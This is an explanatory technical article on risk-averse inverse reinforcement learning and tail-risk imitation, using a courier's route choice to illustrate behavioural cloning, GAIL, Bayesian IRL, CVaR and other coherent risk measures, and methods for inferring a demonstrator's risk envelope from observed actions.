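# Risk-averse inverse reinforcement learning and tail-risk imitation

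## Learning from demonstrations when actions can turn out badly

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine learning system observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward or cost function that would explain it. Most versions assume that the person cares only about average results. Risk-averse IRL also accounts for the person's attitude to rare, costly outcomes. Tail-risk imitation, a related field, aims to train a system from demonstrations so that both its worst runs and its average run compare well with the demonstrator's. The "tail" is the high-cost end of the range of possible outcomes, where rare disasters lie.

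The demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour supplies the data (many papers say "expert"), and the learner is the system that learns from that data and then acts. Engineers use demonstrations largely because cost functions are hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position and much else. Although both could drive, they did not believe they could specify the weights. Demonstrations can also spare a robot some trial and error. In the physical world, a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*.

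### A courier with two routes

A courier can deliver a parcel by two routes. The main road always costs 10. The shortcut costs 4 with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.05 the courier has a collision and the cost is 60. The average cost of the shortcut is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 60 = 6.8, which is 3.2 less than the main road.

The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (situations), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a cost for each pair of state and action. It usually also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which gives later costs less weight. In the courier example, the starting state is the depot, the two actions are the two roads, and the shortcut leads to one of two states, a clear run or a collision.

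A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy once produces a sequence of states and actions, and the total cost is the sum of the costs along that sequence, discounted in some models. Because chance affects every step, the total cost is random, and each policy has a distribution of total costs. The classical theory summarises that distribution by its mean. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes the classical aim as maximising an expected total or average reward. Since reward is cost with the sign reversed, this is the same as minimising the expected total or average cost.

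Two further definitions make the mean easy to handle. The occupancy measure of a policy, d(s, a), is the expected number of times, with discounting if any, that the policy takes action a in state s. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the fact that expected total cost is linear in it:

E[total cost] = Σ d(s, a) × c(s, a), summed over all pairs of state and action.

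Whoever knows how often a policy visits each pair, and what each pair costs, knows its mean cost.

The other definition concerns the cost function. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, but that the weights are unknown. They call the expected feature totals under a policy its feature expectations. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. The courier example needs three features, which count main-road trips, clear shortcut trips and collisions. Their weights, as costs, are 10, 4 and 60. One trip by the shortcut has feature expectations (0, 0.95, 0.05), so its expected cost is again 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 60 = 6.8.

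### Three ways to learn from the courier

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, in which a model learns from demonstrated state-action pairs to predict the action from the state. An early example was ALVINN, a neural network for keeping a vehicle in its lane. The networks have grown deeper since then, but the principle has not changed, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). Cloning needs no cost function and no practice in the environment.

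When a learner trained to copy demonstrations begins to act, a small error takes it into a state that the demonstrations never covered. Its next prediction there is likely to be worse, and the errors compound. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between the distribution of states that the demonstrator's policy reaches, which supplies the training data, and the distribution that the learner's own policy reaches. This matters a good deal for rare dangers. For example, a careful driver almost never skids, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how to recover from a skid.

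IRL followed by planning first infers a cost function from the demonstrated behaviour and then computes a good policy for that function. Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that the inference has no unique answer, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They used heuristics to choose among the candidates, favouring rewards that most sharply separate the observed policy from the alternatives.

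Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator on average without identifying the true reward. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the search. When the algorithm stops, a suitable random mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. The mixture's expected reward is then also within ε of the demonstrator's, because the difference in reward equals the weights times the difference in feature expectations, and the weights have length at most 1. This bound holds whatever the demonstrator's true weights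 are. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows slightly faster than the number of features and with the inverse square of ε.

The price is computation, because every round contains a full planning problem. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, removes the intermediate cost function and trains the policy directly against a classifier. Training repeats three steps:

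1. Run the current policy and record the pairs of state and action it produces.
2. Update the classifier, D, so that it better separates those pairs from the demonstrator's. D(s, a) is near 1 for pairs typical of the learner and near 0 for pairs typical of the demonstrator.
3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D(s, a) as the cost, so that pairs typical of the demonstrator become cheap.

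When the classifier can do no better than chance, the learner's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, using trained policies as demonstrators. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of it. Cloning did better on one task, a simple reaching arm, and GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the demonstrators. The idea has lasted, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) sorts the methods that learn from recorded states and actions into two strands, behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation.

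Ho and Ermon also proved a connection between IRL and GAIL. If a learner infers a cost function by maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard form of IRL, with no restriction on the functions it may consider, and then plans for that cost, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. IRL followed by planning is therefore another way to match how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state.

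### Keeping several cost functions in play

If many cost functions fit the same behaviour, choosing one discards information. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proposed keeping them all and assigning each a probability. The learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to candidate reward functions before seeing any behaviour, and uses Bayes' theorem to update this to a posterior over rewards as demonstrations come in.

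The revision needs a likelihood: how probable is the observed action if a given reward function is the true one? Ramachandran and Amir assume that better actions are exponentially more probable. In terms of cost, let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Then

P(a | s) = exp(−β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b.

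This is the softmax, or Boltzmann, model. β expresses confidence in the demonstrator's skill. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these terms. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the approach's practical advantages, including that it works with partial demonstrations and imperfect demonstrators. The posterior usually can't be computed exactly, so programs draw a large sample of reward functions from it instead.

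Suppose an observer knows everything about the courier's problem except the penalty the courier assigns to a collision, and considers 60 and 200 equally likely. The shortcut averages 6.8 if the penalty is 60 and 13.8 if it is 200, so the main road is the better choice only in the second case. With β = 0.5, the courier takes the main road with probability 0.17 if the penalty is 60 and 0.87 if it is 200. Seeing the courier take the main road once raises the observer's probability that the penalty is 200 from 0.50 to 0.84, and seeing it a second time raises it to 0.96.

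The arithmetic is right, but it depends on Q being an expected cost. The model can therefore explain a courier who avoids the shortcut only as making a mistake or as assigning a collision a cost above 124, which gives the main road the lower expected cost. It cannot represent a courier who puts the cost of a collision at 60 but dislikes the gamble. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the framework allows any other model of the demonstrator, with its own likelihood, but the softmax over expected values is a common choice.

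The learner averages again when it chooses a policy. Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's loss as how much worse it does than the best policy under the same reward function. They show that planning for the posterior's mean reward minimises the expected loss over the posterior. After one observed trip, the mean collision cost is about 177 and the shortcut averages about 12.7, so the learner takes the main road. Because the calculation uses only the posterior mean, a learner certain that the cost is 177 would make the same choice as one whose posterior is split between 60 and 200 with a mean of 177.

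### Equal averages, unequal disasters

The classical criterion ranks routes by mean cost, so it would rank a toll road that cost 6.8 on every trip equal to the shortcut, even though the toll road never costs 60.

Imitation has the same blind spot. If the courier makes two deliveries a day, one by the main road and one by the shortcut, and a collision on one trip does not affect the other, the day costs 14 with probability 0.95 and 70 with probability 0.05. A learner trained by Abbeel and Ng's method may settle on a mixture of two policies, tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to use the main road for both deliveries or the shortcut for both. Its feature expectations are the same as the courier's (one main-road trip, 0.95 clear shortcut trips and 0.05 collisions a day), and so is its mean cost of 16.8. The method's guarantee therefore holds, but about one day in 800 the learner has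 two collisions, at a cost of 120, while the courier's worst possible day costs 70.

Matching the full occupancy measure is a stricter requirement, so the same criticism applies to GAIL only with qualification. Ho and Ermon's framework covers policies that depend only on the current state, and among those the occupancy measure determines the policy. A perfect match would therefore reproduce the demonstrator's whole distribution of outcomes, good and bad. But people often act on what has already happened to them, which such policies cannot represent, and in practice the match is only approximate. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that two policies can have close occupancy measures and still differ widely in conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost across a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. They also cite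 experiments in which policies trained by GAIL lacked desirable tail properties. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, call the standard algorithms, including behavioural cloning and GAIL, "inherently *risk-neutral*".

Small samples make the problem worse. Ten recorded trips by the shortcut have a 60% chance of containing no collision. In that case, a learner that relies on those trips alone would estimate the shortcut's cost at 4.

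A better reward function cannot always fix this. In a single choice between two roads, a large enough penalty for collisions ensures that a policy with the highest expected reward also behaves cautiously. But *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that none of the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic) can be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current step. Part of the intuition is that a risk-averse agent may need to act differently depending on what it has already lost, whereas there is always a policy that maximises the expected sum of such rewards while ignoring the past.

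Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that demonstrators are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected cost. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, argue that people are often far from risk-neutral, and that a robot built on this assumption could misjudge a human driver with catastrophic results. They replace the expected cost with a coherent risk measure, one of a family of rules for scoring uncertain costs that ranges from the average to the worst case. In a simulated driving game with ten participants, their model predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral one, especially where a collision was possible.

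Three questions need separate answers once the average is no longer enough. The first is what risk the demonstrator accepts. A courier who counts a collision as a loss of 60 and keeps to the main road gives up 3.2 per trip for a certain outcome, and a learner would have to infer that preference from the choices alone. The second is what risk the learner runs, since it may match the courier's average but have a worse tail, as the coin-tossing learner does. The third is how sure the learner can be of what the demonstrator wants. The first two concern chance on the road, but even a learner that knew the exact odds of every route could still be unsure whether the courier counts a collision as a loss of 60 or 200.

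## Measuring tail risk, in outcomes and in beliefs about the reward

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, so that a person or program can compare options. The mean is one such measure, and the highest possible cost is another. Rockafellar (2007) criticizes both in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*. The mean suits long-running operations, where good and bad luck average out, but nobody would accept a building that was safe only on average. Planning for the worst case puts all the weight on the most extreme outcome, however unlikely it is. The courier's shortcut has a worst case of 60 whether collisions happen on one trip in twenty or one in a million. Tail measures lie between the mean and the worst case, and depend on a chosen fraction of outcomes, taken from the worst end.

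### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Call that fraction the worst share, α. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at its edge, that is, the smallest z such that the total cost Z is no higher than z with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }.

For α = 0.1, the shortcut's VaR is 4, because a clear run has probability 0.95 and the definition requires only 0.9. The main road's VaR is 10. A courier who ranked routes by VaR would take the shortcut even if a collision cost 60,000.

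Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost within the worst share. The worst tenth of trips by the shortcut contains every collision (5% of trips) and an equal number of clear runs, so

CVaR_0.1 = (0.05 × 60 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.1 = 32.

The main road scores 10 again, and is now the better route.

Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the mean cost given that the cost is at least the VaR. That works for continuous distributions but not for the courier. Every trip by the shortcut costs at least 4, so the simple definition gives the overall mean, 6.8. Counting only costs strictly above 4 gives 60. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, clear up the confusion with a definition that takes just enough of the boundary outcome to fill the worst share, which is how the calculation above reaches 32. ("Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR.)

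They also prove that CVaR changes continuously with α. VaR need not. The shortcut's VaR jumps from 4 to 60 as α drops below 0.05, while its CVaR is 4 + 2.8/α for any α from 0.05 to 1 and climbs smoothly to 60. It passes 10 at α ≈ 0.47, so a courier who minimises CVaR takes the main road for any worst share below about 47%. (Notation varies between papers, and some write α = 0.9 for the worst 10%.)

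For computation, the most useful form of CVaR is a minimisation formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over v of { v + E[max(Z − v, 0)] / α }.

The expression inside the braces is a threshold v plus the average excess over v, divided by α. For the shortcut at α = 0.1, v = 0 gives 68, v = 10 gives 35 and v = 4 gives the minimum, 4 + (0.05 × 56)/0.1 = 32. The minimising threshold is the VaR, so one minimisation gives both the VaR and the CVaR. An optimiser can search over policies and thresholds together, without first working out which outcomes belong to the tail.

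### Four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for a measure of risk and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have all of them. For a measure ρ applied to costs Z and Z′, they are:

- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). An option that never costs more cannot be riskier.
- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a. A certain toll of 2 adds exactly 2.
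- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0. Counting in cents instead of euros should not change the ranking.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two risks together are no worse than the two apart, since one may turn out well when the other turns out badly.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR are all coherent. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* confirms this for CVaR, including for discrete losses such as the courier's. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean as a safety margin gives a measure that is not coherent, because it can violate monotonicity. If the main road always has a loss of 10, and another road has a loss of 10 on nineteen days out of twenty and zero on the other, the second road is never worse. Yet its mean plus one standard deviation is 9.5 + 2.2 = 11.7, against 10 for the main road.

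VaR violates subadditivity, meaning that the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose the courier has three parcels to send by the shortcut. Sending them all in a single van triples every cost, so the day costs 12 with probability 0.95 and 180 with probability 0.05. The courier could instead send them on three separate trips with independent risks of collision. Both plans cost 20.4 on average. With the tail set at the worst 10% of days, the single van has a VaR of 12. The separate trips have a VaR of 68, because the chance of at least one collision is 14%, while their individual VaRs sum to only 12. A courier who minimized VaR would therefore put all the parcels in one van. CVaR gives the opposite ranking, at 96 for the single van and 72.1 for the separate trips. Acerbi and Tasche raise the same concern in finance, where managing risk by VaR may fail to encourage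 diversification.

### A worst case over probabilities

The axioms have a consequence that is not obvious from reading them. When the number of outcomes is finite, a measure is coherent if and only if it equals the highest expected cost over some fixed set of probability distributions. In the form that Singh and colleagues use,

ρ(Z) = max over ζ in B of Σ p(i) ζ(i) Z(i),

where p(i) is the probability of outcome i, ζ(i) is a non-negative weight that raises or lowers it, and the reweighted probabilities still sum to 1. The set B must be closed, bounded and convex. It is the risk envelope. If it contains only the original probabilities, ρ is the mean. If it contains every possible reweighting, ρ is the worst case.

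CVaR has a particularly simple envelope, in which no weight may exceed 1/α. Godbout and Durand (2025) describe this envelope as a budget in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. At α = 0.1, the maximum weight is 10, which raises the courier's chance of a collision from 0.05 to 0.5. The highest expected cost is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 4 = 32, as before.

The number 32 could therefore describe either of two couriers. One knows that the chance of a collision is exactly 5% and cares mostly about bad days. The other doesn't know the chance, thinks it might be anything up to 50%, and plans for the worst of these. Decision theorists call known odds risk and unknown odds ambiguity, and a coherent measure covers both. The envelope is also what Singh and colleagues infer from a person's choices.

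People treat known and unknown probabilities differently. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people choose the first urn when offered $10 for drawing red, and choose it again when offered $10 for drawing black. No single estimate of the second urn explains both choices, because the first choice implies that fewer than half its balls are red and the second that fewer than half are black. A different utility for money doesn't explain them either, since the only prizes are $10 and nothing. Both choices do make sense if people consider an envelope of possible probabilities and judge each urn by its lowest expected prize. If the share of red in the second urn may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, its lowest expected prize is $3 for either colour, compared with $5 from the first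 urn.

### Alternatives to coherent measures

Economists had a theory of choice under risk long before the axioms of coherence. In expected utility theory, a person applies a function u to each possible cost and minimises the average, E[u(Z)]. If u curves upwards, large costs count for more than their size and the person avoids gambles. An exponential u leads to the entropic risk measure,

ERM_β(Z) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)].

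*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) calls it one of the most common risk measures. The measure approaches the mean as β falls to 0 and becomes more cautious as β grows. With β = 0.1, it scores the shortcut at 30.7, close to the CVaR of 32.

The entropic measure is not positively homogeneous. With β = 0.025, the shortcut scores 9.7, narrowly beating the main road. If every cost doubles, the shortcut scores 30.9 and the main road 20, so the courier switches. Some increase in caution with higher stakes is plausible, but the exponential form produces far too much. Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, which Singh and colleagues cite against entropic risk, shows that slight aversion to moderate gambles implies absurd aversion to large ones. A person with exponential utility who barely refuses a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110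 has a β of about 0.0009. With that β, they also refuse any coin toss that risks $800, even if the prize is a billion dollars. A person who uses CVaR with a worst share of 95% refuses the small bet too, but accepts the $800 one once the prize exceeds about $890.

Coherent measures have the opposite weakness. Their scores scale exactly with the stakes, so none can represent a courier who takes a gamble for small sums but refuses the same gamble scaled up until it could ruin them.

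Maurice Allais devised another test of expected utility. People first choose between a certain 1 million and a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of 5 million. Expected utility rules out this combination, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of 1 million removed from both, and a shared component cannot affect the choice.

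A coherent measure can reproduce the pattern. One example, stated for gains, is a score equal to 10% of the mean plus 90% of the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. In millions, the certain million scores 1 and the first lottery scores 0.949. Both lotteries in the second pair average zero over their worst tenth, so the ranking depends only on their means, and the 5 million lottery scores higher, at 0.050 compared with 0.011. CVaR at the worst 10% alone would rank the second pair equal.

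Mixtures of CVaR at several worst shares, with the mean as the case α = 1, are spectral risk measures. They belong to a wider family, the distortion measures, which replace the probability of exceeding each cost level by a function h of that probability. The courier's shortcut costs at least 4 and costs 56 more with probability 0.05, so its score is 4 + 56 × h(0.05). Setting h(t) = t gives the mean, and h(t) = min(t/α, 1) gives CVaR. VaR sets h to 0 up to α and to 1 above it, which is why a 5% chance of collision doesn't affect the score at α = 0.1. The main road is the better choice under any of these measures when h(0.05) exceeds 6/56, or about 0.11.

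Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a still larger class of measures. Real preferences may concern quantiles or the spread of outcomes, which the coherent measures often exclude. They also let h both rise and fall, so that the class includes measures of pure dispersion. Their argument describes people well but is a weaker guide for a machine, since a learner that faithfully adopted a person's reliance on VaR would also adopt the preference for sending all the parcels in one van.

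Most of these measures lead to the same choice for the courier, but they assign widely different numbers, except for the main road, which scores 10 on every one.

| Measure | Shortcut's score | Better route | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | Shortcut | Yes |
| VaR, worst 10% | 4 | Shortcut | No |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 32 | Main road | Yes |
| Worst case | 60 | Main road | Yes |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 19.0 | Main road | No |
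| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 30.7 | Main road | No |

### Risk over many steps

A policy usually makes many decisions, and information arrives between them. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, treat measuring risk in this setting as a different problem from the single-period case. A designer can apply the risk measure once to the total cost of the run, or at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk score of what follows. The two methods give the same result for the mean but usually give different results for CVaR.

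Three independent trips by the shortcut have a whole-run CVaR of 72.1 at the worst 10%. Scored step by step, each trip contributes 32, for a total of 96. The scores differ because their envelopes differ. The step-by-step score raises the chance of a collision to 0.5 on every trip, so the probability of three collisions in a row rises a thousandfold, from 0.000125 to 0.125. The whole-run score can make any sequence at most ten times as likely. Step-by-step scoring can therefore be very cautious over long runs, and its result is harder to interpret because 96 is not the average of any particular tenth of days.

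Whole-run scoring can also produce time-inconsistent plans, which the courier later abandons even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose that each morning the courier's van breaks down with probability 0.1, at a cost of 100, and that the courier then chooses a road. Viewed from the start of the day, the worst tenth of days are exactly those with a breakdown. The best plan minimises the average cost of those days, so it takes the shortcut after a breakdown (106.8 on average) rather than the main road (110). But if the van breaks down and the courier applies the same rule to the rest of the day, the shortcut scores 32 and the main road 10, so the courier takes the main road instead. Han, He and Liu (2026) chose step-by-step scoring to avoid such plans in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*.

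To carry out the original plan, the courier has to remember something about the morning. One option is to carry forward an adjusted worst share. After a breakdown it rises from 0.1 to 1, because the whole of the rest of the day now lies in the tail, and at α = 1 CVaR is just the mean. The general rule is

CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of Σ p(s) ξ(s) CVaR_{αξ(s)}(Z given s),

where s is the next state, p(s) its probability and ξ(s) a weight of at most 1/α. The weighted probabilities must again sum to 1. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and co-authors built a planning algorithm on this rule. It works backwards from the end of the run and picks the best action for every combination of state and worst share. Many later methods adopted it.

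Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the algorithm can give the wrong answer, however finely it divides the range of worst shares. Their counterexample uses returns, which are converted to costs here by subtracting each from 100. A run starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B always costs 90. In state A, the safe action costs 100, while the gamble costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing with probability 0.6. The worst share is one half. A policy that plays safe has a worst-half average of 100, and one that gambles has (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. Randomising between them does not help, so the lowest achievable worst-half average is 100, but the algorithm reports 96.

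Let w be the reweighted probability of starting in state A. The error arises because the algorithm chooses an action separately for each w, whereas a real policy must commit to one action in state A before the maximisation over w. The safe policy scores 90 + 10w, so it looks worst at w = 1, where it scores 100. At w = 1, however, the adjusted worst share in state A is also 1, so the gamble scores its mean of 60 and the algorithm switches to it. The highest score that remains is 96, at w = 0.6, a score no policy achieves.

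The rule is still correct for scoring a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the adjusted worst share, and Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier authors missed the fault. They also show that a similar decomposition does find the best policy for VaR. Godbout and Durand later traced the error to policies that do act on the adjusted worst share. The rule can make such a policy look better than its true CVaR, and they construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting worst share. They advise training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters. The error is a concern for safety work because it makes the algorithm understate how bad the tail outcomes are.

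Tracking the cost so far is a sound alternative, and the counterexample does not affect it. The method follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed threshold v, minimising E[max(Z − v, 0)] is an ordinary expected-cost problem, provided that the state includes the running cost. The planner solves this problem for different values of v and keeps the best solution. The drawback is an extra continuous variable in the state. The entropic measure does not need this variable because, as Santos and colleagues note, some policy that depends only on the current state and time is optimal for it in standard Markov decision processes. This helps to explain the measure's popularity despite Rabin's objection.

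### Doubt about the reward

All these scores treat the courier's costs as known. Suppose instead that a learner has watched the courier and believes that a collision has a cost of 20 with probability 0.8 and 200 with probability 0.2. The probability that a collision happens is unchanged. The shortcut's expected cost is 4.8 if a collision has a cost of 20, and 13.8 if the cost is 200.

A learner that averages over the two beliefs gets a score of 6.6 and takes the shortcut. One that considers only the worst 20% of its beliefs gets 13.8 and takes the main road. This second learner is risk-neutral about accidents and is cautious only because it may have inferred the courier's reward incorrectly.

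Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, distinguish aleatoric risk, which is chance in how events unfold, from epistemic risk, which is doubt about the demonstrator's reward. Their method computes a policy's expected return under each candidate reward and applies CVaR across the candidates. They see no obvious way to adapt methods that match a demonstrator's risk aversion to this purpose.

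A learner can be cautious about either kind of uncertainty, both, or neither. The main road always scores 10. With a worst share of 20% in each case, the shortcut scores as follows.

| | Average over beliefs about the reward | Worst 20% of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over outcomes | 6.6 | 13.8 |
| Worst 20% of outcomes | 17 | 53 |

We can also pool both kinds of chance into one distribution. A trip then costs 4 with probability 0.95, 20 with probability 0.04 and 200 with probability 0.01, and the worst 20% averages (0.01 × 200 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.15 × 4)/0.2 = 17. This matches the lower-left entry of the table only because the shortcut's VaR is 4 under both beliefs; in general the pooled score is at least as high. Pooling is simple, but a reader can't tell from the 17 alone whether it comes from a dangerous road or a poor understanding of the courier.

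Over 1,000 independent trips, luck on the road largely averages out, but doubt about the reward does not, because the same unknown penalty applies to every collision. The total expected cost is either 4,800 or 13,800, and more driving does not bring the two figures closer. Resolving the doubt takes more information about the courier. If the learner established that a collision counts as 20, even the worst 20% of outcomes by the shortcut would average only 8, and the shortcut would beat the main road on every entry in the table. If a collision counted as 200, that average would be 53.

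Han and colleagues give a general framework in which an inner risk measure handles randomness in states and costs, and a separate outer one handles uncertainty about the model. They motivate it with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the exact distribution of incomes. Pooling combines the plausible distributions into one and takes the average income of its poorest 5%. The layered version computes that average for each plausible distribution, then takes the mean of the lowest half of those averages. They consider the layered version fairer and easier to interpret, and the courier's numbers support the latter claim.

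Their outer layer, however, covers uncertainty about transition dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another), not about the reward. For the courier, that would be uncertainty about whether collisions happen on 5% or 10% of trips, which a learner can reduce by counting collisions.

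## Inferring a demonstrator's risk measure from observed choices

A person's choices constrain their risk envelope, which can't be observed directly. Suppose the courier has taken the shortcut and can decide how much to slow down. Slowing makes a collision less damaging but leaves its probability at 5%. If the courier slows by u, the cost of a clear run changes from 4 to 4 + u², and the cost of a collision changes from 60 to 60 − 10u + u². A courier who acts on a collision probability of q minimises expected cost by slowing by 5q. A risk-neutral courier who knows the odds therefore slows by 0.25, and one who minimises CVaR over the worst 10% slows by 2.5, because that measure raises the effective collision probability to 0.5.

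In 2017 Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors showed how to infer the risk envelope from a demonstrator's actions. Singh and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, extended the method and proved when it converges. They assume that the demonstrator minimises some coherent risk measure and knows what can go wrong, but not necessarily how likely it is. In the simplest version, the learner also knows the cost function.

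### One action, one half-space

Let g_i(u) be the cost of action u if outcome i occurs. The demonstrator chooses u to minimise the highest expected cost over the envelope. If the learner observes the action u*, it solves

τ′ = max over v of Σ v(i) g_i(u*), subject to Σ v(i) g_i′(u*) = 0,

where v is a probability distribution over outcomes and g_i′ is the derivative of g_i. The constraint comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimum under constraints must satisfy. It keeps only those distributions under which a small change of action would not lower the expected cost. Both the objective and the constraint are linear in v, so this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. The envelope must then lie in the half-space of distributions whose expected cost at u* is at most τ′.

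To see why, let τ* be the demonstrator's own risk score for u*. If u* is optimal, the KKT conditions guarantee that some distribution in the envelope satisfies the constraint and has an expected cost of τ*. The linear programme maximises expected cost over a set that includes this distribution, so τ′ is at least τ*. No distribution in the envelope has an expected cost above τ*, so none has an expected cost above τ′.

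If the courier slows by 2.5, a clear run has a cost of 10.25 and a collision has a cost of 41.25. Slowing slightly more would raise the first cost and lower the second at the same rate, so the constraint holds only at a collision probability of 0.5. That gives τ′ = 25.75, and the half-space contains every collision probability up to 0.5, so this one observation rules out the higher ones.

An action at its limit reveals much less. Suppose the van could slow by at most 1, and the courier slows by 1. Any collision probability from 0.2 upwards would explain this. The linear programme returns the highest, 1, so the half-space excludes nothing. A choice between two roads is also a poor source of half-spaces, because taking the main road shows that the envelope reaches at least 0.107 but sets no upper limit on it. The method works best with actions that vary continuously, such as speed or steering,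 and that stay away from their limits.

### From half-spaces to an envelope

The learner starts with every possible distribution and removes those that each new half-space excludes. The remaining set is an outer approximation, so it always contains the true envelope. Since a coherent measure takes the worst expected cost over its envelope, the inferred score for any gamble is at least as high as the true one. The inferred demonstrator is therefore never less risk-averse than the real one, in the sense that if the real courier prefers a certain cost to a gamble, the inferred courier does too. The two may still rank a pair of gambles differently, because the extra distributions in the approximation may raise the score of one gamble more than the other.

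Singh and colleagues prove that the learner's predictions converge to exact ones given infinitely many optimal demonstrations, from states that come arbitrarily close to every state in some bounded, convex region. The cost must vary continuously with the state. For each outcome, it must also be strictly convex in the action and must not stay low for arbitrarily extreme actions. Strict convexity ensures that there is only one best action. Without it, the outer approximation remains valid, but they leave convergence as an open problem.

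The theorem covers the demonstrator's actions but not the risk envelope. A courier who is certain that the chance of a collision is 0.5 also slows by 2.5. The learner infers the same range, from 0 to 0.5, for both couriers and predicts both speeds correctly.

In a simulated test with ten state variables, five control inputs and three possible disturbances, the error in predicted actions dropped sharply within ten demonstrations, and the approximation was close to the true envelope after about 20. But the simulated demonstrator never made a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes real demonstrations as noisy and sometimes suboptimal, with features that miss things the demonstrator cared about. Half-space pruning cannot correct for these problems. If the courier's envelope extends to 0.5 but the courier once slows by only 2, the learner discards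 everything above 0.4. Later observations can only remove more, so one mistake can leave the inferred courier permanently less cautious than the real one.

### When the learner does not know the costs

Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, with unknown weights c(h). Coherent measures don't depend on the unit of cost, so the weights can be scaled to sum to 1. The expected cost now contains products of two unknowns, the probability v(j) of outcome j and the weight c(h) of feature h. Singh and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, z(j, h), which makes the problem linear again. The pruning then proceeds as before in the larger space of these variables.

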